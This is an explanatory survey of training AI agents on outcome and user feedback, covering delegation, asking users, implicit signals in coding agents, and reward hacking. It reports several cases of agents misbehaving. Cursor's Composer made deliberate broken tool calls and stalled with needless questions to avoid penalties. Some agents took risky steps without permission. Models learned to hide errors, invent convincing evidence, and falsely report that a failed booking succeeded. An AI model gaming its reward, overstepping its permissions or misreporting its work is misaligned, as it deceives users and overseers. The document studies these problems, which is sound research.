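No users took part in the training. GPT-5 compared answers with reference answers, and a program checked changes in databases. A language model wrote the "user preferences", such as a wish to search only local files for privacy, and a second model checked them.

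*History Matters* trains a coordinator with a smaller set of choices. The coordinator assigns each school maths problem to one of three unchanged models, either directly to the strongest or down a chain to a cheaper one. Its reward counts correct answers and subtracts the costs of solving problems and handing them over. After training, the system answered 98.2% of questions correctly, at about half the cost of using the strongest model for everything, which scored 97.1%.

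The researchers then let several models receive the same question and pass it among themselves, which increased the coordinator's choices from 3 to 189. After the same number of training episodes, its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 98.6% on the same questions for the coordinator with three choices, at little more than half the cost. The extra choices brought no benefit here, which fits the argument for a small set of options.

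These accuracy figures depend on an answer key, because the system retried a question up to three times when a stored label showed that its answer was wrong. A deployed coordinator would need a person or an automated checker to assess each answer before it could retry in the same way.

The study also covers agents that have no reason of their own to accept delegated work. In a simple game, an agent that helped lost 1 point and the other agent gained 100. Two agents that learned separately never helped each other. When they could make payments in a virtual currency under a fixed contract, they helped at every opportunity.

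### Revising an answer or calling an expert

Agents that work on a problem together also have to decide when to trust one another. In *Learning to Deliberate*, a small separate network decides whether each agent persists, refines its answer or concedes to a peer, using the agents' answers and signs of their confidence. The reward has two parts:

$$r = (\text{correct after} - \text{correct before}) + (\text{group correct with the agent} - \text{group correct without it})$$

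Each term is 1 or 0. An agent gains 1 from the first part if it corrects its own mistake and loses 1 if it abandons a right answer for a peer's wrong one. The second part rewards changing the group's answer from wrong to right.

In this reinforcement learning, answer keys and code tests were used to judge the answers. The agents persisted 19.1% of the time before training and 78.8% afterwards, and their average accuracy on six sets of maths, knowledge and coding problems rose from 52.1% to 55.4%. The researchers interpret the change as better self-assessment, but an agent would also learn to persist if its revisions spoiled answers about as often as they improved them.

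*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of calling an expert. Its method is called "metacognitive" policy optimization because the agent has to assess what it knows. The agent can evaluate its peers' answers and endorse one, create a new answer, or defer to the expert. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for creating an answer or a larger one for deferring. If the expert were right 95% of the time and the penalty for deferring were 0.1, the agent should defer when its own chance of being right is below 85%.

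Because the agent has only three choices, the method can score all of them in the same situation and compare each score with the average. A second training loop teaches the agent to reproduce the expert's answers, so it needs less help later. The table shows the effect on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU).

| Stage | Maths: deferred | Maths: correct | Knowledge: deferred | Knowledge: correct |
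|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 88.2% | 19% | 68.3% |
| Training the decisions | 26% | 88.4% | 15% | 70.5% |
| Also learning from the expert | 17% | 89.9% | 5% | 73.6% |

Training only the decisions reduced the calls for help but barely changed accuracy in maths. Learning from the expert's answers improved accuracy more on both datasets.

The "human expert" was GPT-4o-mini. The system could consult this stronger model, while the methods it beat had no outside help. In maths, the system led the best of them by about three points before training, so much of its final five-point lead came from access to the expert. On the knowledge questions, it led only after training. The researchers set a constant cost for deferring, but a real expert might be slow to reply or unavailable, and the cost of an interruption would vary from case to case.

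### Learning to question users

Asking a user differs from calling an expert because only the user knows what they want. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to ask users what they want while helping with documents, code and maths. The model chooses among all possible replies, including questions. The reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it, which is $Q(x, o)$ with each reply treated as an option.

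To estimate this average, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The score is the quality of the final result plus a model judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Asking a question increases this penalty because it gives the user more text to read and write.

In simulated tests, the best version solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same Llama model when it was only prompted to ask questions. For code, the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. The trained model also got much higher ratings for interactivity, but this is less informative because its training rewarded it for such ratings.

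Unlike the other systems here, the finished assistant was also tested with real people. The researchers asked 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write documents with an anonymous AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with assistants without this training, and people spent 10.4% less time. What the model learned from simulated users therefore carried over to real ones, at least for writing. The study doesn't show whether the model could have learned from the workers' own ratings. The researchers also didn't test tasks in which a wrong guess is hard to undo, such as a non-refundable booking.

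In *Towards Full Delegation*, Jiang, Ju and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained an AI travel agent to discover preferences that a simulated traveller had not mentioned. Each traveller's profile had 54 entries, such as a preferred airline or a need for disabled access, and about a fifth counted as critical. The reward combined the accuracy of the agent's final picture of the traveller with a model judge's rating of its questions.

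Imitating synthetic conversations raised the agent's accuracy on critical entries from 0.30 to 0.42, and three rounds of DPO then raised it to 0.44. The trained agent needed about 11 rounds of conversation instead of 15.

Fifty-eight annotators helped design this reward by scoring 200 sample conversations on five qualities. The researchers then dropped "helpfulness", which overlapped with all the others, and merged two qualities that the annotators rated similarly. People did not score the agent's attempts during training.

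### Where the feedback came from

| System | Choices | Source of the verdicts in training | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong, Song and colleagues | Plans for a whole task | Scores from the simulation | Corrected the first plans |
| Liu and colleagues | Milestones and plans | Automatic checks | Nothing |
| Su and colleagues | Tools and models | GPT-5 and database checks | Nothing |
| *History Matters* | Three models | Stored answer labels | Nothing |
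| *Learning to Deliberate* | Persist, refine or concede | Automatic checks | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues | Evaluate, create or defer | Automatic checks | Nothing; GPT-4o-mini played the expert |
| Wu and colleagues | Any reply, including a question | Reference answers and a model judge, with a simulated user | Tested the finished assistant |
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions to a traveller | The simulated traveller's profile and a model judge | Helped choose what to reward |

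These experiments show that outcome feedback can train decisions about how to proceed, but not that human verdicts can, because no system in the table learned from them. A score based on an answer key doesn't depend on how often the agent interrupted someone, and a simulated user always replies. A real user may ignore a question, or mark down a good result because the agent asked too many. The lower rating would then already partly penalize asking, and subtracting a separate penalty would count that part twice.

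### Judging when to ask and actually asking

Developers could instead have people label the decision itself, by asking them whether the agent should take a proposed action. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested how informative such labels are. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The possible responses are to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs that are meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

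Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha. In the phone study described earlier, experts judging whether an agent had succeeded reached 0.78 on the similar kappa statistic. The comparison is loose because many of the scenarios were borderline by design, but it suggests that people may find it easier to agree on whether a task succeeded than on whether the agent should have asked. However, outcome verdicts can reward an agent that took an unauthorised risk and got lucky.

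An agent trained to match human labels could also learn to look for alarming words without considering what is at stake. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on keywords, such as words that suggest risk. It matched the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models in the study, but its decision changed between the two scenarios in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Training on matched pairs would reward this shortcut less.

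Pochampally also turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. All ten models stopped to ask less often in these tasks than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause. In the tool version, the models came up with the action themselves, answered in a different format and saw no mention of permission. The scenarios were also synthetic, so the rates may not match those in real use. Still, a developer who trained an agent only to judge proposed actions couldn't assume that it would ask more often while working. To find out, evaluators would have to check how often the agent asked in attempts where it could have.

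The models did much better with written rules. In a further test, three of them received a policy stating when to act and when to ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100% accuracy. A rule such as "ask before dropping any condition the user has set" might therefore prevent the hotel agent's mistake without any training. Feedback would still have to cover cases without a written rule.

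## Learning from the reactions of real users

Most of the experiments so far avoided human verdicts because of their cost. A company whose agent already has users can observe their reactions at little extra cost. If the hotel user cancels the booking an hour later and reserves a refundable room by hand, the developer learns something about the outcome without asking. Researchers call this kind of evidence *implicit feedback*.

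Published examples come mainly from coding agents. Programmers' tools record their replies to the agent, their edits to its work, and whether they keep or delete that work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users corrected, redirected or otherwise pushed back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns. The agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

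### Whether the code survives

Programmers often submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase, which the maintainers *merge* if they accept it. A merge therefore seems like a natural sign that an agent's work was good. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used merges as one source of labels for 38,241 conversations with agents on OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents.

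Merges turned out to be crude labels, because all the work linked to a pull request gets the same label. Several conversations may contribute to one request, and the user may undo the agent's changes or add fixes before the merge.

The researchers therefore cut the conversations into *segments*. A segment begins with a message from the user and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. If the user then asks for a correction, a new segment begins. For each segment $s$, they measured *code survival*:

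$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final merged change}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{all lines added or modified in } c}$$

$C_s$ is the set of commits (saved changes) that the agent made in the segment. Suppose it made two, of 80 and 20 lines, and the merged change contains 50 lines of the first and all of the second. The segment's survival is then 70/100, or 0.7.

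Survival scores credit each segment separately, but few segments have one. Of 151,837 segments, 5,349 (4%) had a survival label and 9,750 (6%) a merge label. A missing label isn't a sign of failure. Many segments produce no commit, for instance when the user only wants an explanation, and the researchers left others unlabelled because they couldn't clearly trace a commit to them.

### A critic that learns from 24 features

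To use the other 96%, Wang, Chen and colleagues defined 24 features that a model can recognise in a conversation without knowing how the work turned out. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction, skipping tests, repeating a failed action or taking a risky step without permission. Nine concern the user's next message, including corrections, complaints and requests to undo the work. The last two cover technical failures, such as a network outage.

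OpenAI's o3 model labelled the features in every segment. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features of all segments and the outcome of those that had one. The features give the critic far more to learn from than the outcomes alone. The feature labels may contain errors, since the critic's labels were compared with o3's and not with people's.

One test checked whether the critic could distinguish segments whose code survived from those whose code did not. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

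| What the critic learned from | AUC on code survival |
|---|---|
| 4,238 benchmark attempts | 0.45 |
| Real conversations with survival labels | 0.65 |
| Real conversations with survival labels and the 24 features | 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts, where automatic tests measure success, did no better than chance on real outcomes, with an AUC of 0.48 for predicting merges. A few thousand real labels accounted for most of the improvement. The features helped less consistently. They raised the AUC when a segment counted as a success only if every line survived, but the critic reached just 0.54 when half the lines were enough. Adding the features lowered the AUC for merges from 0.64 to 0.58.

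They were more useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts at the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. On 148 tasks, some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. On these tasks, a random pick would succeed 57.9% of the time, while the critic's first choice succeeded 73.8% of the time. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is less than five percentage points, because the choice makes no difference on the other 352.

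Without the features, the critic's success rate on the 148 tasks was 63.6%. It improved the choice among Sonnet's attempts by 7.0 points but worsened the choice among Opus's by 8.1, so it seems to have learned something specific to Sonnet's attempts. The critic with the features improved both, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. The critic trained only on benchmark attempts reached 45.6% on the mixed tasks, well below random choice.

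Training an agent on the selected work produced modest gains. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in three ways, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Segments used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Random | 46.2% |
| Highest scores from the critic | 47.8% |
| All of the code survived | 50.4% |

The critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model, a difference that chance could easily produce. Selecting by observed survival solved 19 more, which is better evidence that users' decisions contain a useful signal, though the critic captured only part of it.

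### Behaviour that survival doesn't penalise

The same paper compares success rates for segments with and without each feature. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Feature | Real conversations | Two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| User asks to undo the work | −13 | Not applicable |
| Agent misunderstands the request | −5 | −16 to −25 |
| Agent skips reasonable tests | −1 | −14 to −21 |
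| Agent leaves the work incomplete | +1 | −21 |
| Agent takes risky steps without permission | +5 | No clear effect |
| Agent keeps repeating a failed action | +6 | −19 to −20 |

Incomplete work and skipped tests, which strongly predict failure on benchmarks, made almost no difference to the real outcomes. The user may have completed the work in the next segment or not minded the lack of tests. Risky steps and repeated failures were associated with slightly better outcomes. This doesn't show that such behaviour helps, because agents may, for instance, get into loops mostly in long sessions with users who are determined to finish.

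A more worrying possible explanation for the result on risky steps is that they include pushing code to a project's main branch without the user's consent, which may itself help the code end up in the final version. An agent trained only to maximise code survival would have no incentive to ask for consent first.

### What the user writes next

Most segments have no survival score, but in a longer conversation nearly every response gets a reply. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, uses these replies to judge the responses. Its data are 125,528 trajectories in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work.

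A model judge, Qwen-Plus, labeled the assistant's full response to each user message in the conversations as positive, neutral or negative, based on the user's next message. "No, revert it" is an explicit rejection. Rephrasing the same requirement is an implicit rejection, and accepting the result and adding a new requirement can count as implicit approval.

The judge had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also recorded whether the user was fair. If the user objected even though the assistant had followed its instructions, the label stayed negative but the judge marked the objection as unreasonable.

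Excluding the rounds in which users first described their tasks, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. According to the paper, users complain when something goes wrong but move on when it goes right, so most successes end up among the neutral rounds, along with mistakes the user hasn't noticed yet. The judge had high confidence in 81.8% of the negative labels, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. It attributed 57% of the negative labels to errors in carrying out the work and 21% to misunderstandings.

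The share of negative reactions is far below the rate of pushback in *SWE-chat*. The users and agents were different, but the definitions probably explain part of the gap too. Redirecting an agent counts as pushback, but a judge told to prefer "neutral" may decide that the user has only changed their mind.

### Span-level KTO

With so few positive labels, and one response to each request, the Qwen team couldn't easily form pairs of better and worse attempts. It adapted KTO, which needs only single labels. In the new version, called Span-KTO, the unit is a *span*, meaning the assistant's response to one request. The score $r(S)$ of a span $S$ is the one that ordinary KTO uses, a measure of how much more likely training has made the agent's output, but it covers only that response and not the whole trajectory. The loss for a span is

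$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_+\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the label is positive} \\ -\lambda_-\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is a running average of span scores, updated with every batch. The constants $\beta$, $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ have the same roles as in ordinary KTO. Suppose the user rejected a response whose score is 5, with $\beta = 0.1$, $z = 0$ and $\lambda_- = 1$. The loss is $-\sigma(-0.5)$, or −0.38. If the score falls to −5, the loss drops to −0.62, so training makes the rejected response less likely. For neutral spans, the method uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the response.

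Each of these labels judges the outcome of one request, though the paper describes them as process-level feedback. If the hotel user wrote "this room isn't refundable", all eight steps would get the negative label.

The Qwen team trained models on the same conversations with Span-KTO and with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every response whatever the user thought of it. The Span-KTO model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On an internal set of software tasks, it solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. Each figure comes from a method's best checkpoint, which may favour a method whose results varied more during training.

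A model judge also rated how the agents behaved on tasks they failed. On these tasks, Span-KTO raised the rating for efficiency by 34.5% and the rating for communication by 26.5%. The gains on solved tasks were much smaller. If the ratings are right, the model learned from users' complaints how to fail without wasting time or leaving the user confused, which a pass-or-fail test would not measure.

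### Why throwing out rejected work hurt

A simpler way to use the labels is to give rejected responses less weight in ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the average success rate on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Weight on rejected responses | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding the rejected responses lowered the score by almost five points. The Qwen team concludes that these responses still contain valuable material, which fits the earlier finding that many steps in failed attempts are correct. A programmer may reject a response because of one wrong command after the agent has read the right files and found the bug. But this explanation doesn't account for the whole table. It implies that halving the weight of the rejected responses should lower the score less than discarding them, but halving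 it lowered the score slightly more.

Span-KTO does well even though it makes every token of a rejected response less likely, including those in the sound steps. Routine steps such as opening a file also occur in neutral responses, which the method imitates and which are nearly four times as common as rejected ones. This imitation probably offsets the penalty on routine steps, so that training more strongly discourages behaviour found mainly in rejected responses, though the paper doesn't test this.

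The Qwen team chose not to train a reward model on the reactions, arguing that it would simplify users' varied wishes and that a stronger agent would learn to exploit the simplification. Because the old conversations are labelled only once, the agent can't adapt to the judge during that round of training. The risk of exploitation returns if a company repeats the cycle, as the team hopes to do, because the next conversations to be labelled will involve an agent shaped by the previous labels.

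### Accepting or ignoring a suggestion

Cursor trains its models on people's reactions as they use its product. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can collect many of these reactions.

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, making a suggestion earns on average

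$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The same calculation applies to an agent deciding whether to continue or stop. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The policy gradient requires actions chosen by the current model, so Cursor had to release each update to users before it could collect data for the next. This took one and a half to two hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open rebuild of such a system, points out that GRPO doesn't fit this kind of data. Each request gets one response and one reaction, so there is no group of attempts to compare.

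### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor's Composer is a full coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers train most such agents in simulated environments. One reason to look beyond these comes from Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2. He said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

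The user is even harder to imitate than the computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that learns from real users instead. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its own tests to check that the new version isn't worse in some unexpected way. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

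Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time, an approach known as A/B testing.

| Measure | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but they are small and hard to interpret. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't say whether the percentages are relative or absolute. The first two measures may also be close to the training rewards. If so, an agent that had learned to exploit those rewards would look better on these measures too.

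Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, give more detail about how Cursor measures quality. The company tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's replies. A request for the next feature counts as a strong sign that the work was good, and a pasted error report as a sign that it wasn't. Cursor uses both kinds of evidence, which the OpenHands and Qwen teams studied separately, in A/B tests of the software around its models.

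### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

During real-time training, Composer twice found ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.

The first exploited a filter in the data. Composer acts through tool calls, such as a request to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

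The policy gradient explains how discarded data can have this effect. Suppose that on a hard task the agent makes a real attempt nine times out of ten and a broken call the other time. The real attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the broken call becomes more likely even though it never earned a reward. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

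In the second, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. The case illustrates why questions need a penalty, as discussed earlier.

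Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object. They describe each hack as a bug report that helps to improve the training system. This works only if users' objections affect the reward. Cursor's own filter removed the examples with broken calls, and the reward function didn't penalize the agent for asking questions and leaving the work undone. The developers discovered the second problem through monitoring.

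### Rarer feedback on longer tasks

When Cursor described this system, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of one edit.

Clearer verdicts help, but they may not make up for having fewer. By the earlier calculation, eliminating random errors from verdicts that are wrong 10% of the time reduces the number needed by about a third. If a user who used to react to ten short edits now reacts to one long task, the developer has 90% fewer verdicts, and each covers more steps. Judging the complete result could help more with systematic errors, such as users approving an edit that looks fine but later breaks the program.

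Agents have moved in the direction Cursor predicted. In September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced a coordinator that can keep track of work over months and delegate to thousands of other agents. A single reaction at the end of such a project would provide very little information about any one decision.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, acknowledges this difficulty, noting that one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor addressed it with the written corrections described earlier, which supplement the reward for the whole attempt.

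Users' reactions can also guide training without serving as rewards. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described an "outer loop" in which the company classifies the weaknesses that users report through ratings and comments, then writes tests and harder training tasks that target them. Automatic checks can provide the rewards in these tasks, so a few hundred complaints about the same fault could lead to thousands of training attempts. The method depends on the new tasks reproducing the problems that users reported.

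### Learning from the user's own corrections

A user's correction of the agent's work is more informative than a pass-or-fail judgment because it shows what the agent should have done. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion model at Tencent. When the model proposes code at the cursor, the system records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks the file as the programmer accepts, edits or replaces the proposal. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats the code now between the two recorded passages as the correct completion.

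That text often covers much more than the original suggestion should have, so a second language model cuts it down to one logical unit, short enough for a programmer to check in seconds. Training on these examples raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%.

Dong and colleagues present the method as suitable for any agent whose user is responsible for the result. This is less certain for long tasks. A programmer who leaves a line of code in place has probably read it, but a large project's final state also reflects changes of plan and flaws that nobody found. The final version also doesn't show which of the agent's earlier steps went wrong. If the hotel user replaced the booking by hand, the correction would show the right room but not that the agent should have asked at step 3.

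*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extracts an evaluative signal and a directive signal from the messages and events that follow an agent's action. The evaluative signal indicates how good the action was, and the directive signal indicates how it should have been different. The system learns from repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback while the agent is in use. A reply such as "you should have checked the cancellation terms first" provides both signals, but most users give less informative replies.

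### What each reaction misses

The reactions differ in how soon they arrive, how much work they cover and which mistakes they miss.

| Reaction | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | The user found it useful at first sight | Whether the user later deleted or rewrote it |
| Merge | The maintainers accepted the combined work | Which conversation helped, and what the user repaired first |
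| Code survival | How much of the agent's code people kept | Explanations and other work without code, hidden bugs, unauthorised steps |
| Follow-up message | Problems the user noticed and mentioned | Silent dissatisfaction and problems discovered later |
| Rating | The user's overall impression | Most interactions, because few users give ratings |

Measuring survival can also underrate good code. The OpenHands calculation matches lines by file and text, so a good function that the user moves to another file counts as deleted. So does code that was right when the agent wrote it but became unnecessary after the user changed the plan.

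Ratings are the most direct of these signals, but Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that they may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, or miss bugs the user hasn't found yet. Follow-up messages are much more common, and users often explain in them what went wrong. But the most dissatisfied users may leave the least feedback, because a person who gives up on the agent and does the work alone sends no message.

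Using several signals helps when they miss different things. If a user sends a friendly reply and then deletes all the code, that suggests they found a problem later. A user who complains about code but leaves it unchanged may have been wrong, or may have had no time to fix it. In the hotel task, the user might thank the agent on the day of the booking and try to cancel three weeks later. By then, a system that retrains every five hours would have rewarded the agent many times for similar bookings.

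No combination of user reactions will reveal a harm that users don't notice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared programmers who completed a task with and without coding agents. Those who used agents were more accurate on the initial task but understood their own code less well. When the participants then had to extend that code without help, those who had used an agent did no better than the others. Participants still preferred working with the agents, so a reward based on their satisfaction would have reinforced the behaviour that reduced their understanding.

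## When agents learn to look successful

Random mistakes by evaluators mostly slow training down. Repeated mistakes about the same behaviour do more damage, because training makes any behaviour that evaluators rate highly more likely, including behaviour that only looks good. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without serving the reward's purpose.

### What hiding a failure earns

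Suppose the hotel agent books a non-refundable room. If its report leaves this out, evaluators miss the problem 70% of the time. If the report mentions it, they always mark the attempt as a failure. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The table also includes asking the user first, with the 60% success rate assumed earlier.

| What the agent does | Average reward | How often the user gets the right room |
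|---|---|---|
| Books the wrong room and hides the problem | 0.7 | Never |
| Books the wrong room and reports the problem | 0 | Never |
| Asks before booking | 0.6 | 60% |

An honest report would at least let the user look for another room, but it gets no reward. Hiding the problem is rewarded more than asking, even though only asking can get the user the right room. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because if its reports vary between attempts, training favours those that happen to omit the problem.

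Developers could subtract a penalty $c$ whenever evaluators catch a hidden problem. If evaluators miss a share $m$ of hidden problems and the honest alternative earns $h$ on average, hiding stops paying when

$$c > \frac{m - h}{1 - m}$$

With $m$ at 0.7, asking is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 0.33, and honestly reporting failure is better only if it exceeds 2.33. But training can change $m$. If the agent learns to write reports that get past evaluators 90% of the time, the two thresholds rise to 3 and 9.

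### Which mistakes training exploits

Training can reinforce a trick that exploits an evaluator's weakness only if the agent sometimes tries it and the evaluator rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes this point in a study of model judges that compare answers with a reference. Before training, just 19 of the model's 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, used any of 14 kinds of trick.

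A rare trick can still spread, especially on hard tasks. If one of eight attempts gets past the judge with a trick and the other seven fail, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as for any lone success. If four of the others succeed honestly, its advantage is only 0.77. The hotel agent would find its trick much sooner, because it already drops the filter on most attempts.

A judge's weakness can also become more pronounced in the model it trains. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a trained model that consistently refused to answer where its model judge had only been doubtful. Using a panel of judges didn't help when they shared that doubt.

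### Evidence from human evaluators

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from the research on learning from short clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

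Christiano and colleagues found a different problem in a test where a program replaced the human raters and made all its comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The error was in the reward model, and fresh comparisons during training could correct it. They wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, because the evaluators couldn't see the problem.

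In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with bonuses for correct judgements. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether the model had been trained with RLHF.

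| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

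Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but their answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The experiments covered single outputs from small models, judged under time pressure, so the numbers may not carry over to agents. But the experiments do show that the 70% miss rate in the hotel example is plausible, and that training can raise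 such a rate.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Extra time wouldn't help an evaluator who never sees the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Their evaluator sees only part of a trajectory $\tau$, written $o(\tau)$, and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. In effect, ordinary RLHF then trains the agent on the score

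$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, R(\tau')$$

This is the average true score $R$ of all the trajectories $\tau'$ that the evaluator considers possible, weighted by how likely they seem. An evaluator who sees the hotel confirmation and thinks there is a 70% chance the room is refundable would score the booking at 0.7, whether or not the room is actually refundable.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failed one. An evaluator who usually assumes the agent skipped it will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide its errors.

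Lang, Foote and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate its work. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. The hotel agent might fill its report with details of every page it visited when the user wanted one line. The researchers prove that if a policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best, it must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

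Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled those beliefs found it three times, once by luck. But developers need to know the beliefs to use this method, and it can't recover information missing from the feedback. For example, if a refundable and a non-refundable booking produce the same confirmation page, developers can't tell from the evaluator's verdicts which one the user prefers.

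In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' approval with repeated rounds of KTO. One of their tasks closely resembles the hotel task. A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

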